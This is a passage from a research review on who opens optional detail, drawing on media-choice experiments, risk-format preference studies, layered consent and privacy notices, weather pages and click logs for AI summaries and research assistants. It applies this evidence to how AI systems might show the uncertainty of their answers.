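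The estimates also require many people, because dividing by s magnifies any random error in F − P. With 1,000 people in each of the three groups, the openers' gain of 0.20 would have a margin of error of about 0.15, and the experiment couldn't reliably tell whether openers gain more than non-openers. If only 10% of people opened the link, the margin for openers would be about 0.44, making the estimate nearly useless. The estimate for non-openers, which matters most here, is more precise because there are more of them.

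Gaines and Kuklinski's own estimates are imprecise. They studied political attack ads, and their groups had roughly 35 to 70 people each once they had separated Democrats from Republicans. *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, a software package that reruns their analysis, estimates an effect of −10.0 points on ratings of John McCain among Democrats inclined to choose the treatment, with a standard error of 9.7. It reports no effect clearly different from zero, either for people inclined to choose the treatment or for those who were not.

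### What happened when people got what they would have skipped

Leeper applied the design to 879 participants, using arguments about a proposal to make electricity companies use renewable energy. Some read an assigned article for or against the proposal, and others picked one by its headline. Leeper also told half of the participants that the law was moving through Congress and would affect their bills, and the other half that it probably wouldn't affect them.

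People who thought the law would affect them rated the article's argument on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.65 among those assigned the favorable article, 0.47 among those assigned the opposing one and 0.70 among those who chose, three-quarters of whom picked the favorable article. The formulas give an estimated effect of reading the favorable article rather than the opposing one of (0.70 − 0.47) / 0.75, or about 0.31, for people who would choose the favorable article, and (0.65 − 0.70) / 0.25, or −0.20, for people who wouldn't. The average effect of 0.19 describes neither group well, though the estimate of −0.20 is too imprecise to rule out zero. Among people who thought the law wouldn't affect them, the two estimates were nearly the same, at 0.09 and 0.11.

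The stakes also changed what people picked. When they expected the law to affect them, 88% chose the article that matched their earlier opinion, compared with 63% when they didn't. So these people didn't always choose the same way, and "non-opener" probably also describes a person facing a particular question rather than a fixed type of person.

Experiments that include entertainment come closer to testing whether people choose to get information at all than experiments that offer only two sides of an argument. De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, describe two such designs by Arceneaux and Johnson. In one, researchers randomly assigned half the participants a liberal, conservative or entertainment program and let the other half choose among the three. In the other, participants stated their preferences before the researchers assigned them a program.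 The simple formulas no longer work with three options, because F mixes people who made three different choices. An AI product that offered a point answer, a verbal hedge and a full probability would have the same problem.

De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues combined the two designs in an experiment with 7,298 people. They first asked participants which outlet's article they would rather read: Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. After some unrelated questions, they assigned half the participants an article and let the other half choose. The Fox and MSNBC articles were almost identical, except that one opposed legalizing marijuana and the other supported it.

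Reading Fox instead of MSNBC moved opinions by about 4 points on a 100-point scale among people who preferred the Food Network, and by about 3.5 points among people who preferred Fox. The effect was smaller among people who preferred MSNBC and could have been due to chance. People who would have skipped political news were therefore at least as responsive to it as people who wanted it.

These figures rely on what people said they would choose, which is not always what they do choose. The researchers addressed this with a method from Knox and colleagues. They first assumed that people whose choices didn't match their stated preferences could hold any opinion, and worked out the largest and smallest effects consistent with the data. They then limited how different those people could be and checked how far they could relax that limit before the direction of the effect became uncertain. In *Media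 Measurement Matters*, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues went further by comparing stated preferences with records of people's web browsing.

For uncertainty detail, the outcome that matters is learning rather than persuasion. The most relevant result comes from *Raising the floor or closing the gap?* (Leeper, 2020), a large experiment on knowledge of the crisis in Syria that also let people choose among media. People who would have avoided the news learned about as much from it as people who would have sought it out.

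Leeper draws a gloomy conclusion from this. If everybody learns about the same amount from the news, then showing it to everybody teaches the least informed something but doesn't narrow the gap between them and the best informed. For an AI company, that would be good news, because a patient deciding whether to take a painkiller only needs to know enough to make the right decision, not as much as the most curious user. If users who don't open a link to the detail would learn as much from seeing it as those who do, then hiding it behind the link deprives each of them of as much knowledge as it would an opener.

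Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, cautions that the results of all these experiments depend on what else the researchers offer. More people will pass up a Fox News article for a funny one than for a dull one, so the group of people who "avoid Fox" changes with the alternative, and the estimated effects can sometimes change sign. Srinivasan instead asks people the lowest payment they would accept to watch an ad, in a way that rewards honest answers. In a test with gun-control ads, one ad in favor of gun control had little effect on average but made the issue a higher priority for the people most willing to watch. With AI answers, the effort needed to reach the detail would similarly affect who skips it. People who skip a link directly under the answer are probably a different group from those who don't look through a settings menu, so a gain measured for one group may not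 apply to the other.

### How far chatbots resemble television

Lack of interest should be a weaker obstacle for chatbot users than it was for Prior's entertainment fans. Someone who asks about ibuprofen has already shown interest in the subject, and if they ignore the uncertainty, they skip only a detail about an answer they asked for, whereas someone who watches a sitcom instead of the news skips the whole subject. That detail also takes seconds to read, compared with half an hour for a news program. Chatbot users also have more at stake, because knowing that an answer about their medication might be wrong can change something in their own lives, while knowing who leads the Senate rarely does. Under the model of benefit and effort, these higher stakes give them more reason to look.

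Other differences make the AI case more worrying. Sitcom viewers presumably know that they haven't seen the news, but readers of a point answer may not realize that they have missed anything. If Haugsgjerd and colleagues are right, people who avoid the news still pick some of it up from friends, social media and the few big outlets that everyone uses. But a reader who doesn't open the link is unlikely to learn from anyone else that an answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, because the answer was generated only for that reader.

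The media experiments also used articles and programs that most adults can follow, so Leeper's finding that news avoiders learn as much as anyone else might not apply to percentages.

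## The risk formats patients prefer and the ones they understand

Doctors often have to tell patients how likely a disease or side effect is, so medical researchers know a lot about readers who struggle with percentages. They have presented the same risk as a percentage (12%), a frequency (12 out of 100 women), a bar graph, or a pictogram, also called an icon array, in which 12 of 100 small figures are a different color. Many of their studies ask people which format they like best. If people prefer the formats they understand, an AI company could safely let users choose how to see the 15% chance that an answer is wrong.

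Barnes, Hanoch and colleagues (2016), in *Tailoring risk communication to improve comprehension*, tested whether people understand the risk formats they prefer. They surveyed women who had never had breast cancer but were at high risk because of their relatives' cancers. The women first said which of five formats would be clearest if a doctor were explaining their risk: a percentage, a frequency, a bar graph, a pictogram or a comparison with other women ("twice the average woman's risk"). They then saw five presentations, in random order, of the chance of breast cancer for women in general and for women with a BRCA mutation, which greatly raises it. They answered a multiple-choice question after each presentation and, at the end, stated their preference again.

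Of the 334 women with complete answers, 54.8% first preferred percentages, 25.2% the comparison with other women and 18.0% frequencies. Only seven chose a graph of either kind. By the end, 59.6% had changed their minds, and about half now wanted a graph, usually the bar graph. Women who had answered all five questions correctly had 40% lower odds of switching, although nobody had told them how they were doing. Perhaps the others sensed they were struggling and hoped a graph would help.

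The seven women who preferred graphs at the start averaged 1.14 correct answers on a three-question numeracy test, against 2.08 for those who preferred percentages. Seven is a small sample, and the 171 women who preferred a graph at the end give better evidence of how well people understand the format they like. This table groups the women by their final preference and leaves out the 27 who chose the comparison with other women. The last row is calculated from the others.

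| Final preference | Correct with percentages | With frequencies | With bar graph | With pictogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages (104 women) | 80% | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| Frequencies (32) | 78% | 84% | 84% | 81% |
| Bar graph (139) | 68% | 75% | 65% | 69% |
| Pictogram (32) | 69% | 66% | 66% | 63% |
| All 307 | 73% | 77% | 73% | 74% |

Women who preferred numbers did about equally well with every format, but women who preferred a graph did worst with the graph they preferred. Those who preferred bar graphs got the question right 65% of the time with a bar graph and 75% with frequencies.

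Barnes and colleagues conclude that women who prefer graphs understand risks less well in graphs than in numbers. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Among the women who preferred bar graphs, the differences between formats narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). When the researchers combined the two kinds of graph and compared them with the two kinds of number, the results were 74% for graphs and 80% for numbers, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

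Scores differed more between the groups of women than between the formats. Women who preferred bar graphs scored 6 to 17 points lower than those who preferred percentages, whichever format they saw. So preferring bar graphs seems to have been mainly a sign that a woman found the questions hard, and changing the format would have closed only part of the gap.

The table also allows a rough test of letting people choose a format. If each woman had seen only the format she ended up preferring, about 72% would have answered correctly. That is no better than showing everyone the same format, whichever of the four it was, and 5 points worse than showing everyone frequencies, which only 32 women preferred. Five points is about 16 women, so some of the difference may be chance, but there is no sign here that choosing helped.

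The study has other limits. The graphs were shown in addition to percentages and frequencies, so the amount of information may have confused women more than the graphs themselves did. The researchers didn't randomly assign women to receive either their preferred format or a different one, which would have tested tailoring directly. They also didn't measure graph literacy, although earlier research had found that graphs help people with low numeracy if their graph literacy is high. More than two-thirds of the women were college graduates. Every presentation included a probability, so the results cover the choice between formats and can't show what happens to people who would rather see no probability at all.

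### Do less numerate people choose badly?

If the pattern in this study holds generally, people who find numbers hardest would benefit least from being able to choose a format. Results from other studies only partly support this pattern.

Bradley, Hunt and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*. They randomly assigned 858 people in the UK, mostly parents or parents-to-be, to see risks surrounding birth in one of seven formats, then showed them all seven and asked for a favorite. An array of 100 little people was both the most popular format overall, preferred by 36%, and the best understood, with 97.5% correct answers when people compared two risks. But participants who got none or two of the four numeracy questions right tended to prefer an array of only ten people, and they compared risks less well with it than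 with the larger one. Ten figures seem to be too few for small risks. Asked whether 2 or 4 in 100 was larger, 15% of those who saw ten figures got it wrong, compared with 2% of those who saw a hundred. There were few low scorers, since 70% of participants answered every numeracy question correctly, and the researchers did not test whether the pattern among them could be due to chance.

*Graph literacy matters* (2020) surveyed people eligible for Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people on low incomes. Most preferred tables or bar graphs, and those who preferred icon arrays to tables tended to have lower graph literacy. Icon arrays were also the least understood format. The average score was 1.80 out of 3 with icon arrays and 1.91 with tables, so a person who chose icon arrays over tables would have understood only slightly less.

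People can also strongly prefer one format over another when they understand both equally well. Scalia, Schubbe and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, randomly assigned 407 people to see one of the two formats showing the risk of stroke and death after three treatments for a blocked artery in the neck. Of those who saw icon arrays, 61% answered all three questions about the risks correctly, as did 59% of those who saw bar graphs. Neither format was better for the half of participants who had less than a perfect score on a test of numeracy and graph literacy. Yet 66% of people preferred the bar graph, and most of them said it was easier to read and understand.

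It is unclear who those people were. Scalia and colleagues report that participants with higher skill were more likely to prefer the bar graph, which would conflict with the idea that less numerate people are drawn to graphs they understand poorly. But the counts in their paper imply that 146 of the 203 less skilled participants (72%) preferred the bar graph, compared with 122 of the 204 more skilled ones (60%). The reported result comes from a regression that adjusts for education, age and other characteristics. That adjustment might explain the reversal, but so might an error in the table or the text. It seems best not to rely on this study for evidence of who prefers which format.

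Two studies found no link between skill and preference. Fallon, Bargary and colleagues (2024), in *Words and numbers*, asked 203 medical and journalism students in Ireland whether they preferred percentages, frequencies or icon arrays. The median score on a numeracy test was 6 out of 6 whichever format students preferred, so the test was too easy to reveal much of a difference. But students who preferred frequencies rated their own mathematical ability 4 out of 7, while the others rated theirs 5. This suggests that people may choose a format according to how good they think they are with numbers. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* (2020) tested summaries of medical evidence and found that biomedical students understood the results better than ordinary consumers did, but the two groups did not differ in which format they preferred.

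Education may affect patients' preferences where their skills vary more. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, Cheung, Wee and colleagues (2010) studied 240 cancer and arthritis patients in Singapore. Of these, 43% preferred frequencies, 32% percentages and 25% words such as "uncommon". More educated patients preferred frequencies more strongly, while the 29 with no more than primary schooling split about evenly. The study also measured patients' willingness to join an imaginary painkiller trial, which was about the same whichever format they saw. It didn't measure their understanding of the risks, so it can't show whether any of them chose well.

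Low numeracy sometimes goes with a preference for a less helpful format, but not reliably enough for a designer to guess one from the other. Numeracy and education more consistently predict how well people understand a risk in any format. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, each additional right answer on the numeracy test doubled the odds of getting all five risk questions right. A woman's initial format preference did not predict whether she would get them right after accounting for numeracy and other characteristics.

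### Numbers, words or both

The clearest preference in this research is for numbers over words alone. The evidence comes from *Making Numbers Meaningful*, a very large review of experiments on presenting health statistics to the public. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) cover the part of that review on single probabilities, the closest match to "85% likely to be right". They graded each conclusion by how credible and consistent the underlying studies were. Of the 13 usable findings that compared numbers with words, eight showed a preference for numbers or numbers with words, two showed a preference for words, and three showed no difference.

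Ancker and colleagues found little else that was consistent. The studies' results conflict on whether people prefer percentages or frequencies, numbers or graphs, and bar charts or icon arrays. The reviewers conclude that preferences may not be reliably tied to formats, and may depend on what people are used to and what they need to find out. They did not analyze people with high and low numeracy separately, because too few studies were comparable, so the review can't settle the disagreement about who chooses badly.

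People's preference between even two similar charts can depend on what they need to find out. The editorial *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) reports moderately strong evidence that people prefer bar charts to icon arrays for showing the difference between two risks, but no consistent preference for a single risk. This fits the study by Scalia and colleagues, whose participants were comparing three treatments. Someone reading a chatbot's stated confidence usually sees only one probability, so the preference for bar graphs in treatment studies may not apply.

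Doctors often assume that patients want words. In one survey, only about 35% of obstetricians and gynecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the stated preferences of 12 groups, and in ten of them most people wanted numbers, with or without words.

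A sizable minority do want only words, and following that preference carries the most obvious risk. According to Andreadis and colleagues, people's estimates of what "rare" means ranged from 0 to 80%, and of "common" from 10 to 100%. On drug labels in the European Union, "rare" officially means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, but people on average took it to mean about 10%. A user who asks a chatbot to replace its percentages with words may find "probably right" easier to read but take it to mean a very different probability than the one the system calculated.

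Patients also misunderstand risks given as numbers. Carey, Herrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, tested 210 people at two Australian cancer clinics. About 61% recognized that a 30% chance of side effects means 3 people in 10. When the risk was "1 in 5", 65% correctly chose 20%, but 22% thought it meant 5%. Only 36% recognized that 5% is the same as 50 in 1,000. Patients with no more than a high school education had about 2.6 times the odds of getting at least one question completely wrong.

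The same patients said how they would like a doctor to describe their chances of side effects, remission and five-year survival. Between 38 and 43% wanted both words and numbers, 28 to 30% wanted words alone, and 8 to 16% wanted numbers alone. Carey and colleagues did not compare the two sets of answers, so we don't know whether the patients who wanted words were the ones who misread the numbers. Showing both, as in "probably right (about 85%)", at least gives most people something they asked for, and nobody has to guess what "probably" means.

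### Preferring less detail, or none

Most of the studies so far assume that people want to know the risk. The survey by Carey and colleagues is an exception, because patients could also answer that they didn't want the doctor to tell them. Only one patient chose that answer for side effects, one for remission and six for survival. Another 15 to 16% said they didn't care how the doctor told them. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (2020) reviews an earlier study by Zomorodbakhsch with a similar result. In that study, 42% of patients preferred detailed information in words, 32% preferred detailed information with numbers added, and only 5% chose a short, general version.

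More people may decline the uncertainty detail than the very few these figures suggest. Cancer patients have about as strong a reason to want a probability as anyone, and they were imagining a doctor who would simply tell them, which takes none of the effort of opening a link. The people who answered were also unusually willing to engage with the subject. Carey and colleagues put their risk questions in a second survey, which only 217 of the 361 patients who had agreed to take part returned.

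A doctor can give the chance of remission as 80%, or as somewhere between 65 and 90%, which is more complex but shows how uncertain the 80% is. Ancker and colleagues found only one usable comparison of whether people prefer to see that sort of uncertainty. Its participants preferred several other designs to a cancer test report that included a range, but the designs differed from the report in too many ways to attribute the preference to the range. In a study of quality-of-life graphs by Brundage and colleagues, also covered in *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, patients found line graphs without ranges the easiest to understand and also read them the most accurately. Preference and understanding both favored showing less in that study, but patients may have read the averages correctly while knowing less about how far individual results could differ from them.

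### What a designer can learn from a stated preference

Patients' preferences depend a good deal on when they are asked. Nearly 60% of the women in the main study changed theirs within a single survey. In Singapore, patients first saw the risks in one format and then in all three, and they tended to prefer one they had not been given at first. If new users had to choose how an AI system shows uncertainty before they had seen any of the formats, their choice would be less informed, and the system could apply it for years. Asking after people have tried a few formats would be better, but they might still choose one they understand less well. The women who came to prefer bar graphs had just tried them and done relatively badly.

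Ratings of a format's clarity have a similar weakness, because they depend partly on the reader. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), more numerate participants found the formats clearer in general. A company that surveyed mostly confident users could conclude that its display was clear to everybody. To test whether people understand a format, a designer has to ask questions with right and wrong answers, such as whether a 15% chance of error is more or less than 1 in 5.

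Testing may also make it unnecessary to sort people by preference. *Risk communication in tables versus text* (2020) compared medical information in a simple table, called a fact box, with the same information in paragraphs. People with various levels of education and numeracy understood the table better. If one format works better for nearly everyone, a company can show it by default and offer alternatives to those who want them. But which format is better depends on the aim. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker point out that "1 in 100" makes a risk seem larger than "1%" does, and makes two risks harder to compare. A designer might therefore choose "1 in 100" to alarm people, but should not use it to help them judge a chatbot's answer accurately.

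Preferences could still affect whether people look at all. Ancker and colleagues suggest that people's feelings about a format affect how much attention they pay to it. Suppose 40% of users would read the uncertainty in a bar graph they liked, and 65% of those readers would understand it. Then 26% of users would end up informed. If 75% of readers would understand a frequency, but only 30% of users would read it, about 23% would end up informed, so the bar graph would be the better choice. The reading rates are invented, and these studies can't provide real ones because the researchers showed everyone the formats and asked them to look. Records of what patients open when the detail is optional are closer to a measure of those rates.

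## Records of who opens optional detail

Medical researchers have recorded who opens optional detail, though among people deciding whether to join a study rather than patients considering a treatment. These people get an information sheet about the study's purpose, risks and practical arrangements. The sheets tend to be long, partly because people surveyed about imaginary studies generally say they want more information. If researchers put the sheet online in layers, they can see how much of it people actually open.

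### A consent form in three layers

Kirkby, Calvert and colleagues (2013), in *Informing Potential Participants about Research*, built a layered sheet for a study of blood pressure monitoring in white, South Asian and African-Caribbean patients aged 40 to 74 in England. The opening screen listed 17 questions about taking part, and clicking on one brought up a short answer. From most of the short answers, readers could open the full text that an ethics committee had approved for the paper version, and then a longer explanation with links to evidence.

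Of the 44 people who got this sheet, 18 (41%) opened nothing and another 18 stopped at the short answers. Four people (9%) stopped at the approved text, and four went on to the third level. The median reading time was 57 seconds. With so few people, the percentages are rough, and the true share who open nothing could be from about 28% to 56%.

This table shows how many of the 44 opened some of the topics and stayed long enough to have read them.

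| Topic | Short answer | Approved text | Longer explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 50% | 16% | 5% |
| Expenses | 50% | 11% | 2% |
| Benefits | 46% | 7% | 0% |
| Purpose of the study | 39% | 7% | 2% |
| Confidentiality | 23% | 2% | 0% |
| Dropping out of the study | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Any topic | 59% | 18% | 9% |

Of the 26 people who opened any detail, 22 read about the risks and 22 about expenses, but only six read about dropping out. Seven of the eight people who reached the approved text on any topic read it on risks. This fits the idea that people look for detail where the answer could mean harm or expense for them. It is mildly encouraging for a link labeled "How sure is this?", which is also about what could go wrong.

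The results don't suggest that the people who opened nothing went into the study badly informed. Kirkby and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about the study, scored out of 15. The average was 11 for people with the layered sheet, people with an electronic copy of the ordinary sheet, and people who had answered the invitation email but never went on to either. People who got the sheet on paper averaged 10.

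These are averages for whole groups, so they can't show whether the four people who read most understood more than the 18 who opened nothing. The questionnaire may also have been too easy to pick up a difference. People scored well on confidentiality and ethical review even if they hadn't opened those topics, and the researchers suspected these people were answering from general knowledge. The researchers suggested that a sheet might only need to draw attention to things people wouldn't expect, such as a study that does not keep information confidential.

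General knowledge helps much less with a chatbot. It lets most people guess that a medical study will keep their records private, but not that one answer about ibuprofen has a 15% chance of being wrong and the next a 1% chance.

The blood pressure patients also had a nurse to explain the study and answer questions before they agreed to take part. Kirkby and colleagues recorded only whether people booked an appointment at the recruitment clinic where this happened. Of the people who answered the email but went no further, 59% booked, compared with 48% of those with the ordinary electronic sheet and 36% of those with the layered one. Perhaps many of the non-readers had already made up their minds and had little to gain from the sheet. They might also have booked less often if they had read it. We can't tell from this study, because the researchers assigned only the two electronic sheets at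 random, and the difference between those could easily be chance. Skipping the sheet did people little harm if the nurse told them the same things later, but someone who reads a point answer and takes a tablet has no appointment at which to learn what they skipped.

### Who dropped out before the first click

The figure of 41% leaves out most of the people who read nothing. Of 1,160 people eligible for the research, 276 gave a working email address. Of these, 84 didn't reply, and 106 replied but looked at no electronic information. Only the remaining 86 went far enough for the researchers to assign them one of the two electronic sheets. If all 192 people who replied had counted, and the same 59% of the 86 had opened something, the share opening anything would have been about 26%. (Some of the 106 may have had other reasons to stop, because the website asked for their age and sex and for their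 agreement to join the research on information sheets.)

Kirkby and colleagues report that the 106 non-readers came from more deprived areas than those who read on, which would suggest that optional detail works less well for people who are already worse off. The non-readers' deprivation scores averaged 38.2 and the others' about 34.5. But the researchers also state in their methods section that low scores mean high deprivation, which would make the non-readers the better-off group. The methods section is probably wrong, since high scores on the English index mark deprived areas. Low ranks also mark deprived areas, so scores and ranks are easy to confuse. Even if the non-readers did come from more deprived areas, the difference is small compared with the spread of scores within each group, and differences of this size often arise by chance.

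The same table of participants shows a clearer difference by ethnicity. Of the 106 people who went no further, 44 (42%) were Black or Asian, compared with 16 (19%) of the 86 who continued. That is a reason to worry about who reaches the first layer. But neither ethnicity nor postcode shows whether someone had a decision that the information could have changed.

Kirkby and colleagues took the idea of a layered sheet from Antoniou and colleagues (2011), who had tried one on people considering an online survey about how twins develop in early childhood. Kirkby and colleagues report that between 28 and 30% of people in that study opened nothing, and 88% completed the survey without reading as much as a standard sheet contains. In both studies, which involved quite different groups, fewer than one person in five read the amount an ethics committee would normally expect. Both involved little risk,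 though, and people may well read more before agreeing to try a new drug.

In both studies, what people said they had read did not match the electronic record. This is a good reason to be skeptical of surveys in which people say how often they check an AI system's sources.

### Privacy notices

Websites have used layered privacy policies since at least 2005. The first layer is a one-screen summary under standard headings, with a link to the full policy. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues tested this format in late 2008 for *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*. They gave 749 internet users one policy each, either in full, as a layered notice or in a standardized format called Privacy Finder, and asked them questions about it. Those who got the layered notice had more reason to click through than an ordinary visitor, because they had specific questions to answer and the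 summary often didn't answer them.

Most people given a layered notice apparently stayed on its first page. The researchers inferred this from wrong answers, not click records, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. When asked whether the company could use customers' phone numbers for telemarketing, 28% of people with a layered notice answered correctly, compared with 39% of those with the full policy. Guessing among the three possible answers would have produced about 33%. On a much easier question, whether the site used cookies, 78% of people with a layered notice were right. The figure works out at about 95% for the full policies of the same three companies.

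On one question, accuracy depended heavily on which layer held the answer. People had to find out whether the company offered a web form for leaving its marketing list. O'Reilly's layered notice explained this on the first page, and 92% answered correctly. Microsoft's had a link labelled "Web form", which people had to click to learn what the form was for, and 18% got it right.

People given layered notices answered faster and were more likely to say the policy was easier to understand than most policies. They got more answers wrong, but were about as confident as everyone else that they had understood it. They were surer than their knowledge warranted, which is close to being misinformed in the sense used here. McDonald and colleagues concluded that a layered notice "effectively hides information" unless the first page covers everything users care about.

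McDonald and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which nearly 75% of people said they would read privacy policies if the design were better. But in another study, only 26% of people actually read them, and the researchers believed the rate outside the laboratory was far lower. McDonald and colleagues had also noticed in earlier tests that people rarely expanded the sections of Privacy Finder, so they put all of its text on one page for their experiment.

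### Weather pages

Weather forecasts are more like AI answers, because their optional detail is often about uncertainty. *Assessing and Improving the NWS Point-and-Click Webpage Forecast Information* (Demuth, Lazo and Morss, 2012) studied the local forecast page of the US National Weather Service. The top of the page showed icons for the coming days with temperatures and the chance of rain or snow, so users got a basic probability by default. Links further down included an hourly graph and the "forecast discussion", in which forecasters explain their reasoning and often how confident they are.

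In a survey of 5,078 users, 92% said they used the icons more than half the time, and 31% said they rarely or never used any of the links in the list. The researchers asked the other 69% about particular links. About 22% of all users looked at the forecast discussion more than half the time, and 20% looked at the hourly graph.

These are high rates for optional detail, but the people were unusually keen. More than four in five visited the page at least once a day, and all of them had volunteered for research about it. They were also reporting their own habits, which the consent studies suggest people do badly. However, Demuth and colleagues found that many users hadn't noticed the list of links or paid no attention to it, although it contained information that people said they would like to have. So some people didn't open the detail because they hadn't seen it was there, rather than because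 they had chosen to do without it.

Website records could replace these self-reports. The US National Hurricane Center's site had nearly 100 million visits in the 2014 fiscal year, according to *Dissemination of forecast products through the NHC website* (Zelinsky and Sardi, 2016). That total doesn't show how many visitors went on from a storm's forecast track to the probability of dangerous winds where they live. But *Public Usage of the NHC Website During Recent U.S. Hurricane Landfalls* (Zelinsky, Onderlinde and Sardi, 2018) explains that the Center has tracked the use of individual products since 2015. With those records, the Center could calculate how many people open the probabilities when a hurricane is heading for their coast, and whether they do so more often than people who are only curious.

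### One click in a hundred visits

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the web browsing of 900 American adults who agreed to be tracked in March 2025. When a search page had an AI summary, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

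In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues reanalysed the same data to check whether the difference came from the kinds of search that trigger a summary. Longer searches and questions trigger summaries more often, and they might lead to fewer clicks anyway. After the researchers adjusted for this and for each person's habits, the odds of clicking on a search result were still roughly half as high when there was a summary. They caution that they only observed people, so they can't say that the summary caused the difference.

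Google rejected Pew's findings, calling the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative of its traffic. The method does have weaknesses. The researchers couldn't see the pages people saw in March, so they reran the searches in April, when some summaries may have changed or appeared for the first time. They also recorded only the first three sources in each summary, so if someone opened the full list and clicked on a fourth, it could have counted as leaving Google for another site. And people willing to install tracking software may not search like everybody else. These problems could shift the 1% figure somewhat, but they would have to be very large for clicking on a summary's sources to be common. A better reason for caution is that the data are more than a year and a half old, from a time when only 18% of searches produced a summary.

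The 1% is a rate per visit, so it doesn't show what share of people check the sources. Pew reports that 58% of the panel, or about 520 people, saw at least one summary during the month, and that 12,593 searches produced one, or about 24 per person. If each search counts as one visit, 1% is roughly 126 clicks. These could have come from 126 different people, in which case about a quarter of those who saw summaries clicked at least once, or from five or six people who clicked every time. The difference matters to a company deciding whether a link reaches its users, because in the first case many people know how to check and do so occasionally, perhaps when it matters, while in the second almost nobody ever checks.

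Chapekis and colleagues don't report how many people made these clicks, but their model indicates roughly how much people differ in clicking on ordinary search results. For a short keyword search that produces a summary, the model's coefficients imply that a typical person has about a 3% chance of clicking on a result. The chance is 14% for someone more inclined to click than about five in six people, and under 1% for someone less inclined than five in six. If clicks on cited sources vary as much, few people click on them at close to the average rate.

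Clicking on a source is also different from asking how uncertain an answer is. Someone may open a source to read more about the subject without wondering whether the summary is right, while someone who doubts the summary may check it with a second search, which Pew's categories would count as continuing to search Google. Readers who open a source also have to work out whether it supports the answer and whether it is any good, which takes far more effort than reading "about 85% likely to be right". People might therefore open a short note about uncertainty more often than they open sources. They might also open it less often, because a source can be interesting in itself and a percentage usually isn't.

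Click records can also miss lighter kinds of checking. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that people hovered over references more often than they clicked on them (about 22% versus 12% with ChatGPT). If a system shows the detail when the user hovers over an answer, a log of clicks alone will understate users' interest in it.

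### What scientists open in an AI research assistant

Scientists are probably more inclined to check than people searching Google, since getting the evidence right is part of their job. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, runs an AI research assistant called Asta. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Asta's records of more than 250,000 queries from February to August 2025.

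ScholarQA, one of Asta's two tools, answers a question with a report divided into sections. At first, users see only each section's title and a one-sentence summary. Clicking on a section opens its text, and clicking on a citation in the text opens a card with excerpts from the paper that support the claim. The card links to the paper's page on the search engine Semantic Scholar.

Users opened sections more than they did anything else. They often went straight to what they wanted, skipping the introduction 43% of the time and opening sections out of order in 52% of reports. But they followed a link to a paper in only about 5% of reports. So they were quite willing to click for more of the answer, and much less willing to click for the evidence behind it. Details about uncertainty are more like the evidence, because readers can feel they have the whole answer without them.

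Users opened the supporting excerpts 27% more often on their fourth query than on their first (a relative increase, so a rate of 10% would become 12.7%). Haddad and colleagues interpret this as people discovering that they can verify claims. Some of the increase may also come from which users stayed. Many people left after one query, and those who had clicked on something in their first visit tended to come back sooner than those who hadn't. If curious users stay and others leave, the average rate can rise even when nobody changes their habits.

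Clicks fell instead in Asta's other tool, PaperFinder, which lists papers with a short explanation of why each is relevant. Between the first and fourth query, the rate at which users clicked through to the papers dropped by 24%. Haddad and colleagues think experienced users learned enough from the list itself. A falling rate can therefore mean that the first layer gives users what they need, and a company that tried to maximize clicks on its uncertainty link might end up making the plain answer less informative.

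The measured rates also depend on how long users are observed. In *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools* (2026), Ai2 notes that more than half of ScholarQA's users went back to earlier reports, often hours later. Pew's researchers looked only at what people did immediately after a search. Such a record would count someone who checks an answer hours later, just before relying on it, as never having opened the detail, though that may be a sensible time to check. The Asta data are self-selected, because they include only people who agreed to share their data.

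Few records contain evidence of whether people open the detail when they need it. The Asta records have two rough clues, which suggest different answers. The first is that people who described their situation at length, for example by pasting in part of a draft, had 47% higher odds of following a link to a paper than people who didn't. They had probably put more work into their question, and may have been about to use the answer. The model of benefit and effort predicts higher odds for people with more at stake.

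The other clue comes from about 10,000 ScholarQA reports that Haddad and colleagues had a language model grade. Users followed a link to a paper in 5.5% of the reports graded good, but in only 3.9% of those graded poor. If users mainly clicked to check doubtful claims, the poor reports should have had more clicks. The difference is small, and the grades are imperfect (they agreed with users' own thumbs up or down about three-quarters of the time). Users may also have clicked because a good report led them to papers they wanted to read, but they still checked the poor reports, which most needed it, slightly less often.

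An AI company could run a better version of this test with its own uncertainty link. It could sample answers, have experts mark the wrong ones, and compare how often users had opened the link under wrong and right answers. If the rates were the same, users would be opening the link regardless of whether the answer was reliable. The company would still need an experiment to measure what users lost by not opening it.

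## Experiments with point forecasts, probabilities and both

In weather experiments, researchers usually decide who gets a probability and who gets only a single number, or *point forecast*. Some people therefore see a probability they would never have asked for, and the researchers rarely know which people these are. But some researchers have compared people by numeracy and education, and others have tested displays that give a simple forecast and its uncertainty together.

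### Salting the roads

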